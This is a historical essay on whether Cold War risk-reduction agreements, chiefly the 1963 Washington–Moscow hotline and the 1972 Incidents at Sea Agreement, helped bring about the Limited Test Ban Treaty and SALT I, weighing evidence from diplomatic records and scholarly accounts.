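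The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of Egypt and Israel. Krepon counted the measures between them among the steps that came before a breakthrough. In *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues, 1984), the political scientist David Dewitt confirms that demilitarised zones, observers and regular contact through intermediaries were in place before President Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977. But he says Sadat's change of strategy opened the way to the peace that followed. He also reports the Israeli scholar Yair Evron's view that tacit limits can work during a severe conflict, but only delay a war without political change. The early measures may therefore have given Sadat time to change strategy without causing him to do so.

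### Separate purposes

Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, published an admiring study of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, in 1985. As the title implies, he used "arms control" in the wide sense. He judged the agreement by whether warships and aircraft behaved less dangerously, and concluded that they did, partly because naval officers handled complaints quietly among themselves. By that standard, the agreement was worthwhile whether or not it led to a treaty.

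In 1983, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, praised the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a "functional navy-to-navy process" and said this part of US–Soviet relations was "getting better rather than worse". That November, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles, the main negotiation on nuclear weapons in Europe. Any goodwill the naval officers had built up did not prevent the walkout.

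The US Navy was still unwilling to accept naval arms control in 1989, after 17 years of dealing with the Soviet navy under the 1972 rules. Gray summed up its position that year as "not now", and Vice Admiral Charles Larson said that the Western allies could consider limits on naval forces once there was an agreed regime for land forces in Europe. If working with a rival's officers made an institution readier to accept limits, the American navy should have been among the first to show it. The navy also had good strategic reasons to refuse, since the United States depended on the sea far more than the Soviet Union did, and familiarity would not have removed those reasons.

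The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) makes the same point about the hotline, which it says was valuable for letting adversaries communicate in a crisis, "not for producing arms control treaties". R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, wants the United States to talk to China but sign nothing binding. It also warns that productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints, and says that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 both began with talking. Japan later left the naval treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the convention. R Street therefore accepts part of the stepping-stone claim, that talks can lead to treaties, though it regards that outcome as a danger.

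The objection is about the agreements' purpose, so it does not refute the stepping-stone claim, which is about their effects. Washington and Moscow designed their risk reduction centres to pass on notices, and the centres later served the INF Treaty. In 1963 the White House said it hoped the hotline would be a first step, so at least one party had a second purpose in mind. Keeping the naval channel separate from the missile talks may even have helped a later treaty indirectly, because a channel that depended on progress in those talks would probably have closed with them in 1983.

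In practice the separation was incomplete. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and it complained of repeated Soviet violations of the naval rules. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), Admiral Thomas Hayward, head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review of the agreement, due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Repeated violations would have been a reason to hold the review if it had been purely technical.

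### Small agreements in place of large ones

Jonathan Alford, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, wrote in 1979, in a passage that Dewitt quotes, that confidence-building measures could underpin ordinary arms control or serve as alternatives to it when ordinary agreements "prove impossible to negotiate or sustain" as technology changes. Alford did not mean this as a criticism, but if a measure can stand in for a treaty, a government that doesn't want the treaty can offer the measure instead.

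Agreements like these could take the place of arms control in several ways. A leader who returns from a summit with a signed agreement gets much of the public credit that an arms treaty would bring, without giving up any weapons. Senior officials have limited time, so working on a crisis channel takes weeks away from talks on missiles. A safer rivalry may also reduce the public's fear of war, which is one of the main reasons people demand arms limits.

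Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva, made an angry case against partial agreements in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She accused the two superpowers of staging negotiations for the rest of the world while they went on arming. They banned things that neither much wanted to do, such as placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and left their main programmes alone. The test ban is her strongest example, since both countries tested more after 1963 than before, almost entirely underground. Her targets were mostly weapons treaties, so her argument applies to the hotline only by extension. The extension is fair, because if a ban on atmospheric tests could relieve the pressure for a complete ban, a hotline could presumably relieve some pressure too.

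Maurer's categories help to explain why arms controllers disagree about this. Advocates of disarmament often support modest measures because they can treat each one as part of a long campaign. Those who want stability tend to distrust partial measures, which they see as missed chances to deal with the whole military problem. The two groups can therefore expect the same immediate effects from a small agreement but disagree about whether to sign it.

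Marie-France Desjardins, in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), questioned whether small agreements are easy to reach. She concluded that they demand the same effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security, with the same possibility of failure, and bring "far fewer substantial results". The case for starting small assumes that the first step takes little effort. If she is right, it takes about as much effort as the alternatives and achieves less. Her conclusion fits the Stockholm negotiations, which took more than two and a half years, better than the hotline memorandum, which the two governments settled within months of the Cuban missile crisis. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, also cites her complaint that specialists were applying the label "confidence-building" to too many state activities, which makes the successes look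 more numerous than they are.

Studies disagree about whether the European measures built any confidence. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little sign that the Cold War measures led participants to believe in each other's good intentions, and says military exercises remained a source of friction between NATO and the Soviet Union. SIPRI's *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) credits the measures with "a real part" in easing tension and avoiding conflict. Both can be true, because a general can learn that a particular exercise is not an attack without changing his mind about the country holding it. That would make war less likely but would not remove the obstacles to a treaty.

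The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the Virginia think tank for which Gray wrote his 1989 paper, describes a related problem. Officials who expect the arms control process to improve relations come to value the process for its own sake, and then hesitate to confront a rival that breaks its word. The argument applies to treaties as well as small agreements, but it counts against any strategy that treats the first agreement as the start of a sequence, since each later step gives officials another reason to overlook a violation.

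The substitution objection holds only if a better agreement was within reach. If no limit was available, a hotline displaced nothing and made the two countries safer. Dewitt makes this argument about the Middle East, where he thought governments had to reduce tension even without an arms control regime. For the Cold War, Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, says the small measures "clearly took a back seat" to formal arms negotiations, whereas substitution would have given them priority. He thinks they became the leading means of preventing accidental war only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and then mainly in other regions.

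### Predictions

| Objection | Timing | Who negotiates | When relations sour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Both kinds of agreement bunch after the same shock or change of policy, in either order | The same leaders approve both, but the working teams need no contact | New agreements of both kinds stop |
| Separate purposes | Each agreement follows its own problem, such as collisions at sea or a missile build-up | Specialists in each problem, with little traffic between them | The channel and the naval rules keep working while talks on limits stop |
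| Substitution | Small agreements appear when talks on limits are stuck, and the talks stay stuck | Officials move from limits to smaller matters, or leaders stop pressing for limits | Small agreements multiply and limits do not return |

The dates when talks began are more useful than the signing dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records that the United States proposed naval talks in March 1968 and that Moscow accepted in November 1970, a year after the missile talks had opened. The delay fits a common cause, in which Moscow agreed to talk about ships once it had decided to deal with Washington in general. It could also mean that the missile talks helped bring about the naval ones. A commentary for the U.S. Naval Institute describes Nixon's early push to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a tangible sign to Moscow that he was serious about better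 relations. If so, a weapons treaty helped prepare the way for risk reduction, the reverse of the usual account.

The objections are easier to tell apart in the early 1980s. Ge writes that confidence-building stagnated when relations turned cold under Reagan, which fits the common-cause objection. But the hotline upgrade and the Stockholm talks went ahead in 1984, so the stagnation was partial at most. If small agreements were a substitute for arms limits, we would also expect them in such years, but interest in limits should then have faded. Instead, Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed in January 1985 to open new talks on nuclear and space weapons. Gorbachev took office two months later, so his arrival cannot explain the decision to resume talks.

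## The hotline and the 1963 test ban

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The hotline did not go into service until 30 August, so no message on it can have helped to produce the treaty. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, when the line was open but the two leaders had not needed it. If the hotline helped, it did so through the two governments' agreement to set it up, which Moscow accepted in principle on 5 April and both sides put in writing on 20 June.

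### How the link worked

The hotline memorandum is short and mostly concerns equipment. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, made each government responsible for the link on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its own head of government. The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup, and operators had to be able to switch to it quickly if the cable failed.

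The hotline carried typed messages between teleprinters in Washington and Moscow. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated, so each leader's words arrived as he had approved them. The United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of teleprinters that used the Latin alphabet and received four that used the Cyrillic alphabet, all with a year's spare parts.

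Encryption relied on paper tapes punched with random characters. A teleprinter sends each character as five on-or-off pulses, with the letter A, for example, sent as 11000. The encoding machine compared these pulses with the next five on the tape and sent a 1 wherever the two differed. If the tape read 01101, the machine sent 10101. The receiving machine repeated the operation with an identical tape, which turned 10101 back into 11000. As long as the tapes were truly random and never reused, an eavesdropper could learn nothing from the traffic except its length. Each side made the tapes for the messages it would send and handed copies to the other's embassy. The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States.

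The two governments could run the hotline without revealing secret ciphers or trusting each other's promises, so Washington learned little about Soviet reliability from the exchange of teleprinters.

*Moscow Washington Hot Line Up and Running*, a news item dated 26 August 1963, reports successful test messages in both directions. Soviet sources said the Moscow end was in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office, and that he would receive copies of messages wherever he was. The American end was in the Pentagon. When the line opened on 30 August, Washington's first message was the "quick brown fox" typing exercise, which contains every letter of the English alphabet. Operators kept sending test messages every hour.

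### Two negotiations side by side

| Date | Hotline | Test ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | An early proposal for a direct link fails | Talks open in Geneva on 31 October |
| April 1959 | | Eisenhower offers a halt to atmospheric tests as a first step; Khrushchev refuses |
| April and July 1962 | American and then Soviet disarmament plans include better links between leaders | |
| 27 August 1962 | | Washington and London propose a ban that leaves out underground tests |
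| 12 December 1962 | An American working paper offers the link as a separate measure | |
| 19 December 1962 | | Khrushchev offers two or three inspections a year |
| 5 April 1963 | Moscow accepts | |
| 15 April 1963 | | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offer to send envoys to Moscow |
| 20 June 1963 | Both sides sign the memorandum | |
| 2 July 1963 | | Khrushchev publicly offers a ban that leaves out underground tests |
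| 15–25 July 1963 | | Negotiators meet in Moscow and initial the treaty |
| 5 August 1963 | | Ministers sign |
| 30 August 1963 | The link opens | |
| 10 October 1963 | | The treaty enters into force |

The idea of a direct link was older than the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces it to worries about surprise attack. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 but reached no conclusion. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government as part of a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft on 16 July, but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament plan, which had no chance of acceptance.

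According to *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, reporters asked Kennedy on 23 July 1962 whether he planned a direct line to Khrushchev for emergencies. He said he did not, and that the problem was "not, at the present time, communications" but a difference of viewpoint. The Cuban crisis three months later gave him a reason to care about communications as well.

The American working paper of 12 December 1962, which Miller gives the title "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", allowed governments to adopt its measures together or one at a time. That removed the main obstacle to a teletype line, since neither side now had to accept the other's disarmament plan to get one. After Moscow accepted, Charles Stelle of the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin of the Soviet Union began direct talks on 9 April 1963, as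 the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* reported at the time. They signed the memorandum ten weeks later.

Underground tests made the test-ban talks harder. Governments could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance, but the tremor from a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. American scientists said the only way to be sure was to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

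The two sides came close on the number of inspections but never agreed. By the spring of 1963 the West had cut its demand from about twenty a year to seven, while Khrushchev had offered two or three. He believed that American officials had told Soviet officials this would be enough. In a private letter of 11 April, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy wrote that there must have been "an honest misunderstanding" and that his government had never accepted the figure. Khrushchev had made the offer to please the Americans, who then asked for more than twice as many, so the episode probably left him trusting them less.

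The working paper on the hotline and Khrushchev's offer on inspections came a week apart in December 1962, less than two months after the missile crisis. Progress on the test ban had therefore begun before Moscow accepted the hotline, and the dates are some evidence that fear after the crisis helped both negotiations.

The hotline talks went smoothly from April to June, but the Soviet position on inspections hardened. At the Moscow talks in July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would not accept even one. If the hotline had made him more trusting, he should have been more willing to admit inspectors in July than he had been in December. He may have withdrawn the offer partly because a ban that did not cover underground tests made it unnecessary, but he also made clear that he still suspected the West of wanting to spy.

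### What the leaders and negotiators said

In mid-April 1963 Kennedy had a good opportunity to connect the hotline to the test ban. Moscow had accepted the hotline on 5 April, and he wrote to Khrushchev twice in the next ten days. His private message of 11 April covered the test ban, the spread of nuclear weapons, Cuba and Laos, and proposed sending a personal envoy, but did not mention the hotline. In the second, a joint letter, he and Macmillan argued that agreement on one question would "inevitably help to create confidence and so facilitate other settlements" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). This is almost the modern stepping-stone claim, but the agreement they had in mind was the test ban. They expected it to lead to an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and then to broader ones.

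Khrushchev replied to the private message at the end of April, in *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*. He welcomed the envoy and wrote that the Cuban crisis had given many people new reason to reflect on US–Soviet relations. He also wrote that disarmament needed "faith and still more faith" and that a German peace treaty would create better conditions for it. Like Kennedy, he did not mention the hotline, the one agreement they had just reached. Leaders' letters mostly deal with unsettled disputes, so the omission means little by itself, but it is more notable because both men were discussing how to build confidence.

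Moscow was evidently able to agree on a hotline while it was angry about the test ban. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, tells the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson about a message he had received from the Soviet ambassador that spring. He calls it tough and unpleasant, and says it complained about nuclear testing and Cuba about equally. Khrushchev could not understand why Washington would not accept two or three inspections.

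The talks in Moscow produced the best evidence that anyone saw a connection between the hotline and the test ban. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported a meeting of more than three hours the previous afternoon between Khrushchev, himself and Lord Hailsham, who led the British delegation. Near the end, Harriman brought up the hotline as something the two sides had already achieved. It was, he said, "not big step but was important". Khrushchev agreed it was not a big step. Hailsham hoped for more such agreements. He then said that one step should follow another, as Kennedy had argued in his June speech, and Khrushchev said this was correct.

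A Western negotiator thus put the stepping-stone idea to Khrushchev in person, and Khrushchev accepted it in principle. But the exchange came too late in the meeting to have affected the main decision. Khrushchev had said near the start that he would sign a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and water, and that it needed no inspection. The remark about the hotline followed long digressions on fertiliser, steel pipe and Stalin's character. Khrushchev took up only Harriman's judgement that the hotline was not a big step, and did not comment on his calling it "important". Khrushchev's next recorded comment was a complaint that the West had gone back on its own disarmament proposals, and he said that no deeds had followed the words of Kennedy's speech.

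According to the telegram, Khrushchev also wanted to follow the test ban with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and then with observers at railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads to warn of a surprise attack. He would accept Western inspectors in return for Soviet ones on Western territory. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no, because missiles were a matter for disarmament and he was talking about control. This is almost the same distinction that later writers draw between risk reduction and arms control, but Khrushchev's order was unusual because he put the arms control measure, the test ban, first.

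American and British officials had similar ideas. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, they met in London on 12 July and discussed other subjects to raise in Moscow, including measures against surprise attack and a ban on bombs in orbit. Khrushchev's proposal for observers came to nothing, but in October the United States and the Soviet Union both supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. That resolution is easier to connect with the test ban than with the hotline, because the same officials had discussed the orbital ban and the test ban together that summer.

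In a letter he gave Harriman on 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, Khrushchev treated the test ban as the start of the process. In the translation published as HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), he called the ban "a good beginning" and wanted to build on this "initial success" with a non-aggression pact. The White House, by contrast, had called the hotline memorandum a first step on the day it was signed, five weeks earlier.

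Tsarapkin signed the hotline memorandum for the Soviet Union and also sat beside Khrushchev at the test ban talks on 15 July. If any official carried something useful from one negotiation to the other, he is the obvious candidate. But he had been the chief Soviet negotiator on nuclear testing in Geneva since 1958, nearly five years before he worked on the hotline. Harriman had taken no part in the hotline talks. Tsarapkin could have brought to Moscow a recent impression that the Americans would settle a small matter without trying to add conditions, but there is no sign that he mentioned this to anyone.

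### Why a ban became possible in July 1963

A dispute over how many inspectors to allow had blocked the talks. The two governments ended it by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, because a ban on the other three kinds of test required no inspectors. The hotline had no bearing on that decision.

The decision doesn't explain the timing, though, because the West had offered much the same bargain before. Eisenhower proposed a more limited version in April 1959, and the White House said it was disappointed when Khrushchev turned it down. The United States and Britain presented a full draft covering the three environments in August 1962, and Harriman handed Khrushchev copies of the same draft in July 1963. Khrushchev changed his mind during the eleven months in between.

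Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly because of China. Moscow and Beijing had been quarrelling for years over leadership of the communist world and how to deal with the West, and the quarrel became public in the summer of 1963. The Chinese party sent Moscow a long list of objections on 14 June. Delegations from the two parties began talks in Moscow on 5 July, and *Pravda* printed an angry Soviet reply on 14 July, the day Harriman arrived. According to the Office of the Historian, Harriman told Washington on 18 July that Khrushchev's first concern was his battle with the Chinese. He said Khrushchev would collect as many signatures as he could for the treaty and leave China as the one country refusing to cooperate on a subject that stirred strong feelings in poorer countries.

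The theory fits the dates well. It also gives Khrushchev a reason to want a treaty that many states could join, which the hotline was not. But it was Harriman's inference. When Harriman had raised China three days earlier, Khrushchev looked round the table, asked where the Chinese were, and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing if he could get a visa. Khrushchev admitted to differences with the Chinese over nuclear war but did not say that these had led him to the treaty. The quarrel could also have simply removed a reason not to deal with Washington. For years Khrushchev had risked Chinese accusations of betrayal whenever he did so, and by July 1963 he was hearing them anyway.

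China mattered to the Americans too. Cameron reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called a Chinese bomb the greatest single threat to the status quo in the coming years. Harriman told Khrushchev that a country could not acquire a nuclear force without atmospheric tests, and he wanted as many countries as possible to join a further agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and did not join the ban.

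By 1963 the treaty also required little sacrifice from either side. The Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests at the end of 1962, and Khrushchev told Harriman that there had already been enough. He also said that his government planned to spend less on missiles whether or not there was an agreement, and to put 5.8 billion roubles into fertiliser plants. According to Cameron, the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued to the Senate that the United States was better at underground testing, so a ban on other tests could increase its lead.

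All of these reasons, and the shock of the Cuban crisis, were new or stronger in July 1963 than in August 1962. The hotline agreement was also new, so the dates cannot rule it out as a cause of the test ban, but the case for it is weak by comparison. Khrushchev had strong political reasons to sign, had offered the ban publicly before the talks opened, and agreed that the hotline was a minor matter when Harriman raised it. If a dispute over the cable's route had delayed the hotline memorandum until the autumn, he would very probably still have made the same offer in July.

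He might have dropped the test ban for other reasons. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records that on 17 July Harriman feared Moscow would hold back the test ban to force the West into a non-aggression pact. That was the real danger to the treaty during the talks, and it passed when Moscow settled for a promise of further discussion. The hotline had nothing to do with this compromise.

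### The line in use

The hotline's first serious test came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. Neither leader used it in the weeks of rising tension before the fighting. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on 5 June, the first day of the war, and the two sides exchanged about twenty messages before a ceasefire took hold.

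Many of the messages worked as the hotline's designers had hoped. President Johnson told Kosygin that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel and end the war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*, and a US carrier launched aircraft to help it. Soviet commanders could easily have read this as an American intervention, so Johnson used the line to explain where the aircraft were going and why.

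The messages of 10 June were much more dangerous. Israeli troops were advancing into Syria, and Kosygin wrote that Johnson's information about a halt there was "not borne out". He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". McNamara later summed up the message as "if you want war, you will get war". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

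Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline made the crisis worse. That is possible, but a threat like this would probably have reached Washington anyway. It might have arrived hours later through an embassy, leaving Johnson less time to press Israel before any Soviet military action. He at least learned from the messages how seriously Moscow took the Israeli advance.

Later presidents also used the line to apply pressure. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter sent what he described as the toughest message of his presidency. These messages had no consistent relation to arms control. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I five months after the message about India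 and Pakistan, but Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside within days of sending his. In each case, the fate of the missile agreement depended on the leaders' wider aims.

### From the June war to Glassboro

Kosygin flew to New York in June 1967 for an emergency session of the United Nations on the Six-Day War. He and Johnson met on 23 and 25 June in Glassboro, a college town in New Jersey about halfway between New York and Washington. It was the first US–Soviet summit in six years, and it came about two weeks after the last threatening message on the hotline. The timing alone does not show that the hotline exchange led to the summit, or that the summit led to SALT.

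The war is a better explanation for the meeting than the hotline messages, since Kosygin came for the United Nations debate and would probably have come without a hotline. The messages may have made it easier for Johnson and Kosygin, who had never met, to talk frankly about the Middle East. They could also have given both men a shared interest in avoiding another confrontation like that of 10 June.

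There is little sign that using the hotline during the June 1967 war brought Johnson and Kosygin closer on missiles. Johnson had proposed talks on limiting missile defences in a January 1967 letter, and Kosygin had agreed in principle by early March, three months before the war. At Glassboro, McNamara argued that a race in missile defences would only make both sides build more offensive missiles. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* quotes Kosygin's angry reply, citing the historian Hal Brands: "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!" Johnson went home without a date for talks.

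The US and Soviet governments announced in July 1968, on the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, that they would hold talks on limiting strategic arms. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed the opening of the talks until November 1969. Brands, whose account ChinaTalk follows, thinks that serious negotiation had to wait for rough parity in nuclear arms. Ge also counts parity among the conditions for SALT I. Soviet leaders were also slow to accept McNamara's idea that both countries would be safer if neither could defend itself. Faster communication could not have removed either obstacle. If anything, Glassboro is evidence that two leaders could have a good channel, recent practice in using it and a face-to-face meeting, and still disagree about missile defence.

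### What would settle the case

The American papers most likely to mention the hotline's influence date from just before and just after the Moscow talks. The State Department's *List of Documents* for the period includes the record of a policy meeting on 8 July 1963, a paper of 9 July called "Points to be Explored with the Russians", a report on the negotiations by the British diplomat Duncan Wilson, and a memorandum of 21 August on the events that led to Harriman's mission. If any of them describes the hotline agreement as a reason to expect success or to send a mission at all, that would show that it affected Western calculations. The effect could still have been small, since Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send envoys before Stelle and Tsarapkin finished the hotline text.

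Soviet records matter more because Khrushchev was the one who changed position. He had to persuade, or at least inform, the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, before he offered the limited ban on 2 July. Notes of its discussions between April and July, or Gromyko's instructions for the talks, might give his reasons. If Khrushchev told his colleagues that the hotline negotiations had shown Kennedy could keep a bargain without adding new conditions, that would be the first good evidence for the stepping-stone claim in 1963. If he cited only China, Germany and the cost of weapons, the claim would be hard to defend. Tsarapkin's reports from Geneva are also worth checking for a smaller effect. He and Stelle met privately from 9 April, while the test-ban talks were stuck, and may have discussed the test ban as well as the hotline.

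## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1972 limits on strategic weapons

Washington and Moscow used the hotline mainly in crises, so it gave them little regular practice in dealing with each other. The Incidents at Sea Agreement gave their navies much more, because captains had to apply its rules whenever American and Soviet ships met, and senior officers reviewed each year what had gone wrong. If routine cooperation between rivals makes limits on weapons easier to reach, the effect should be easier to find with this agreement than with the hotline.

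### The rules

Ships of every country follow the Rules of the Road, the international regulations for preventing collisions. According to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, these regulations do not fully account for ships that follow others to watch them. No recognised international rules covered military aircraft that approached foreign warships. The 1972 agreement addressed both problems in ten short articles.

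Under Article I, the rules cover warships, naval auxiliaries and military aircraft. Electronic spy ships count, but submarines count only when on the surface. In Article II the two governments promise to make their captains follow the Rules of the Road and recognise each other's freedom to operate on the high seas.

Article III, on ships, is the longest. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out its terms. Ships must stay "well clear" of each other, and they may not disrupt the other side's formations or manoeuvre in formation through busy sea lanes. A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ships it is watching. An aircraft carrier, for example, usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while planes take off and land, so a surveillance ship that cuts across its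 bow can force it to turn while pilots in the air are running short of fuel. Captains may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in a mock attack, launch objects towards them, or shine searchlights at the bridge, which could dazzle the crew steering the ship.

Article IV requires pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Under Article V, ships must signal before they launch or land aircraft, and aircraft must show navigation lights in the dark. Article VI requires each side to broadcast a radio warning, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger shipping or aircraft.

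The remaining articles keep the rules working. Under Article VII, each navy reports collisions and other incidents to the other side's naval attaché, its navy's representative at the embassy. The U.S. Navy tells its officers that these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, which go through separate channels, so a complaint about a dangerous pass can stay between the two navies. Under Article VIII, the agreement lasts three years and renews automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, so a president angry with Moscow would have had to act to end it. Article IX sets up the annual review, and Article X creates a committee to consider whether ships and aircraft should keep fixed distances from each other.

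At the first annual review, in May 1973, the two sides added a protocol that protected merchant ships, fishing boats and other non-military vessels from mock attacks and dangerous objects. In 1974 they adopted a code of special signals. A ship first indicates, by flags or another signal, that it is using this code, and then sends a short code group to tell the other ship what it is about to do.

### From collisions to signature

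In the first fifteen years after the Second World War, most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces took place in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to take photographs and record radar signals. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites one count of more than 200 American airmen lost. Encounters at sea were rarer because the Soviet navy seldom sailed far from its coast. In the 1960s Moscow built a larger fleet and sent spy ships to follow American carriers. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

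Moscow accepted the American proposal for naval talks only in November 1970, the month in which a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier HMS *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean and two Soviet sailors died. Redden and Saunders think Moscow probably accepted mainly because it feared escalation. The earlier air incidents had involved only a few planes, directed by ground controllers, but whole fleets were now mixing at sea. Over 200 Soviet vessels took part in the exercise Okean in 1970, and a collision between two ships could have drawn in others nearby. During the later negotiations, a Soviet interpreter said privately that his admirals worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to handle ships close to the US Navy.

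Both sides also had spying operations to protect. By 1970 Soviet spy ships and long-range aircraft were operating off the American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them just as Soviet forces harassed American ships and aircraft. Redden and Saunders add that relations were improving. They place the naval agreement after the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the decision to open missile talks, and in their account it added to existing political momentum.

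The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation, and Admiral Vladimir Kasatonov, a deputy commander of the Soviet navy, led the Soviet one. The Federation of American Scientists dates the opening to 1 October, but the U.S. Naval Institute commentary places it in the same week as the 12 October announcement of Nixon's visit to Moscow. The later date fits better, and it means the naval officers negotiated with a summit deadline almost from the start. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

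The main dispute was over distance. Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to state how close a ship or aircraft could come, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. A fixed distance is easy to check, but it creates a moving zone around every warship that the other navy may not enter, which would have hampered American surveillance. In May 1972, days before Nixon left for Moscow, the Soviet side accepted general rules on the understanding that the two navies would discuss distance again later. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May.

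### The missile talks and the agreements of September 1971

SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and later alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. The talks soon stalled over which weapons to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft based in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, which Washington regarded as part of its commitment to NATO. Moscow also wanted to limit missile defences first, but Washington would not limit them without some limit on offensive missiles.

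Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, settled the outline in secret talks that bypassed Smith's delegation. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on a treaty on missile defences and agree on some offensive limits at the same time. The resulting Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. The Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years, at about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines.

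The SALT delegations also produced the accidents agreement and the hotline upgrade. Both sides raised the danger of accidental war in the preliminary talks of 1969, and early in 1971 they set up two special groups under the delegations, one on nuclear accidents and the other on the hotline. By the summer the groups had drafts for their governments to approve, and the US Secretary of State, William Rogers, and Gromyko signed both agreements in Washington on 30 September 1971. The State Department's published accounts describe this sequence. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, also treats both agreements as products of the missile talks in his later history of the period, *Détente and Confrontation*.

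Under the accidents agreement, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to warn the other of accidents, missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction, unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems. The hotline agreement added two satellite circuits, one through the Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites. They entered service in 1978, and the old cable became the backup.

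The governments had opened SALT to limit missiles, found this difficult, and in the meantime completed two easier agreements in the same talks. Garthoff also describes a 1970 Soviet proposal that went beyond limiting missiles. Semenov's side suggested joint action against any third country that launched a "provocative" nuclear attack. The Americans took this to mean China and refused.

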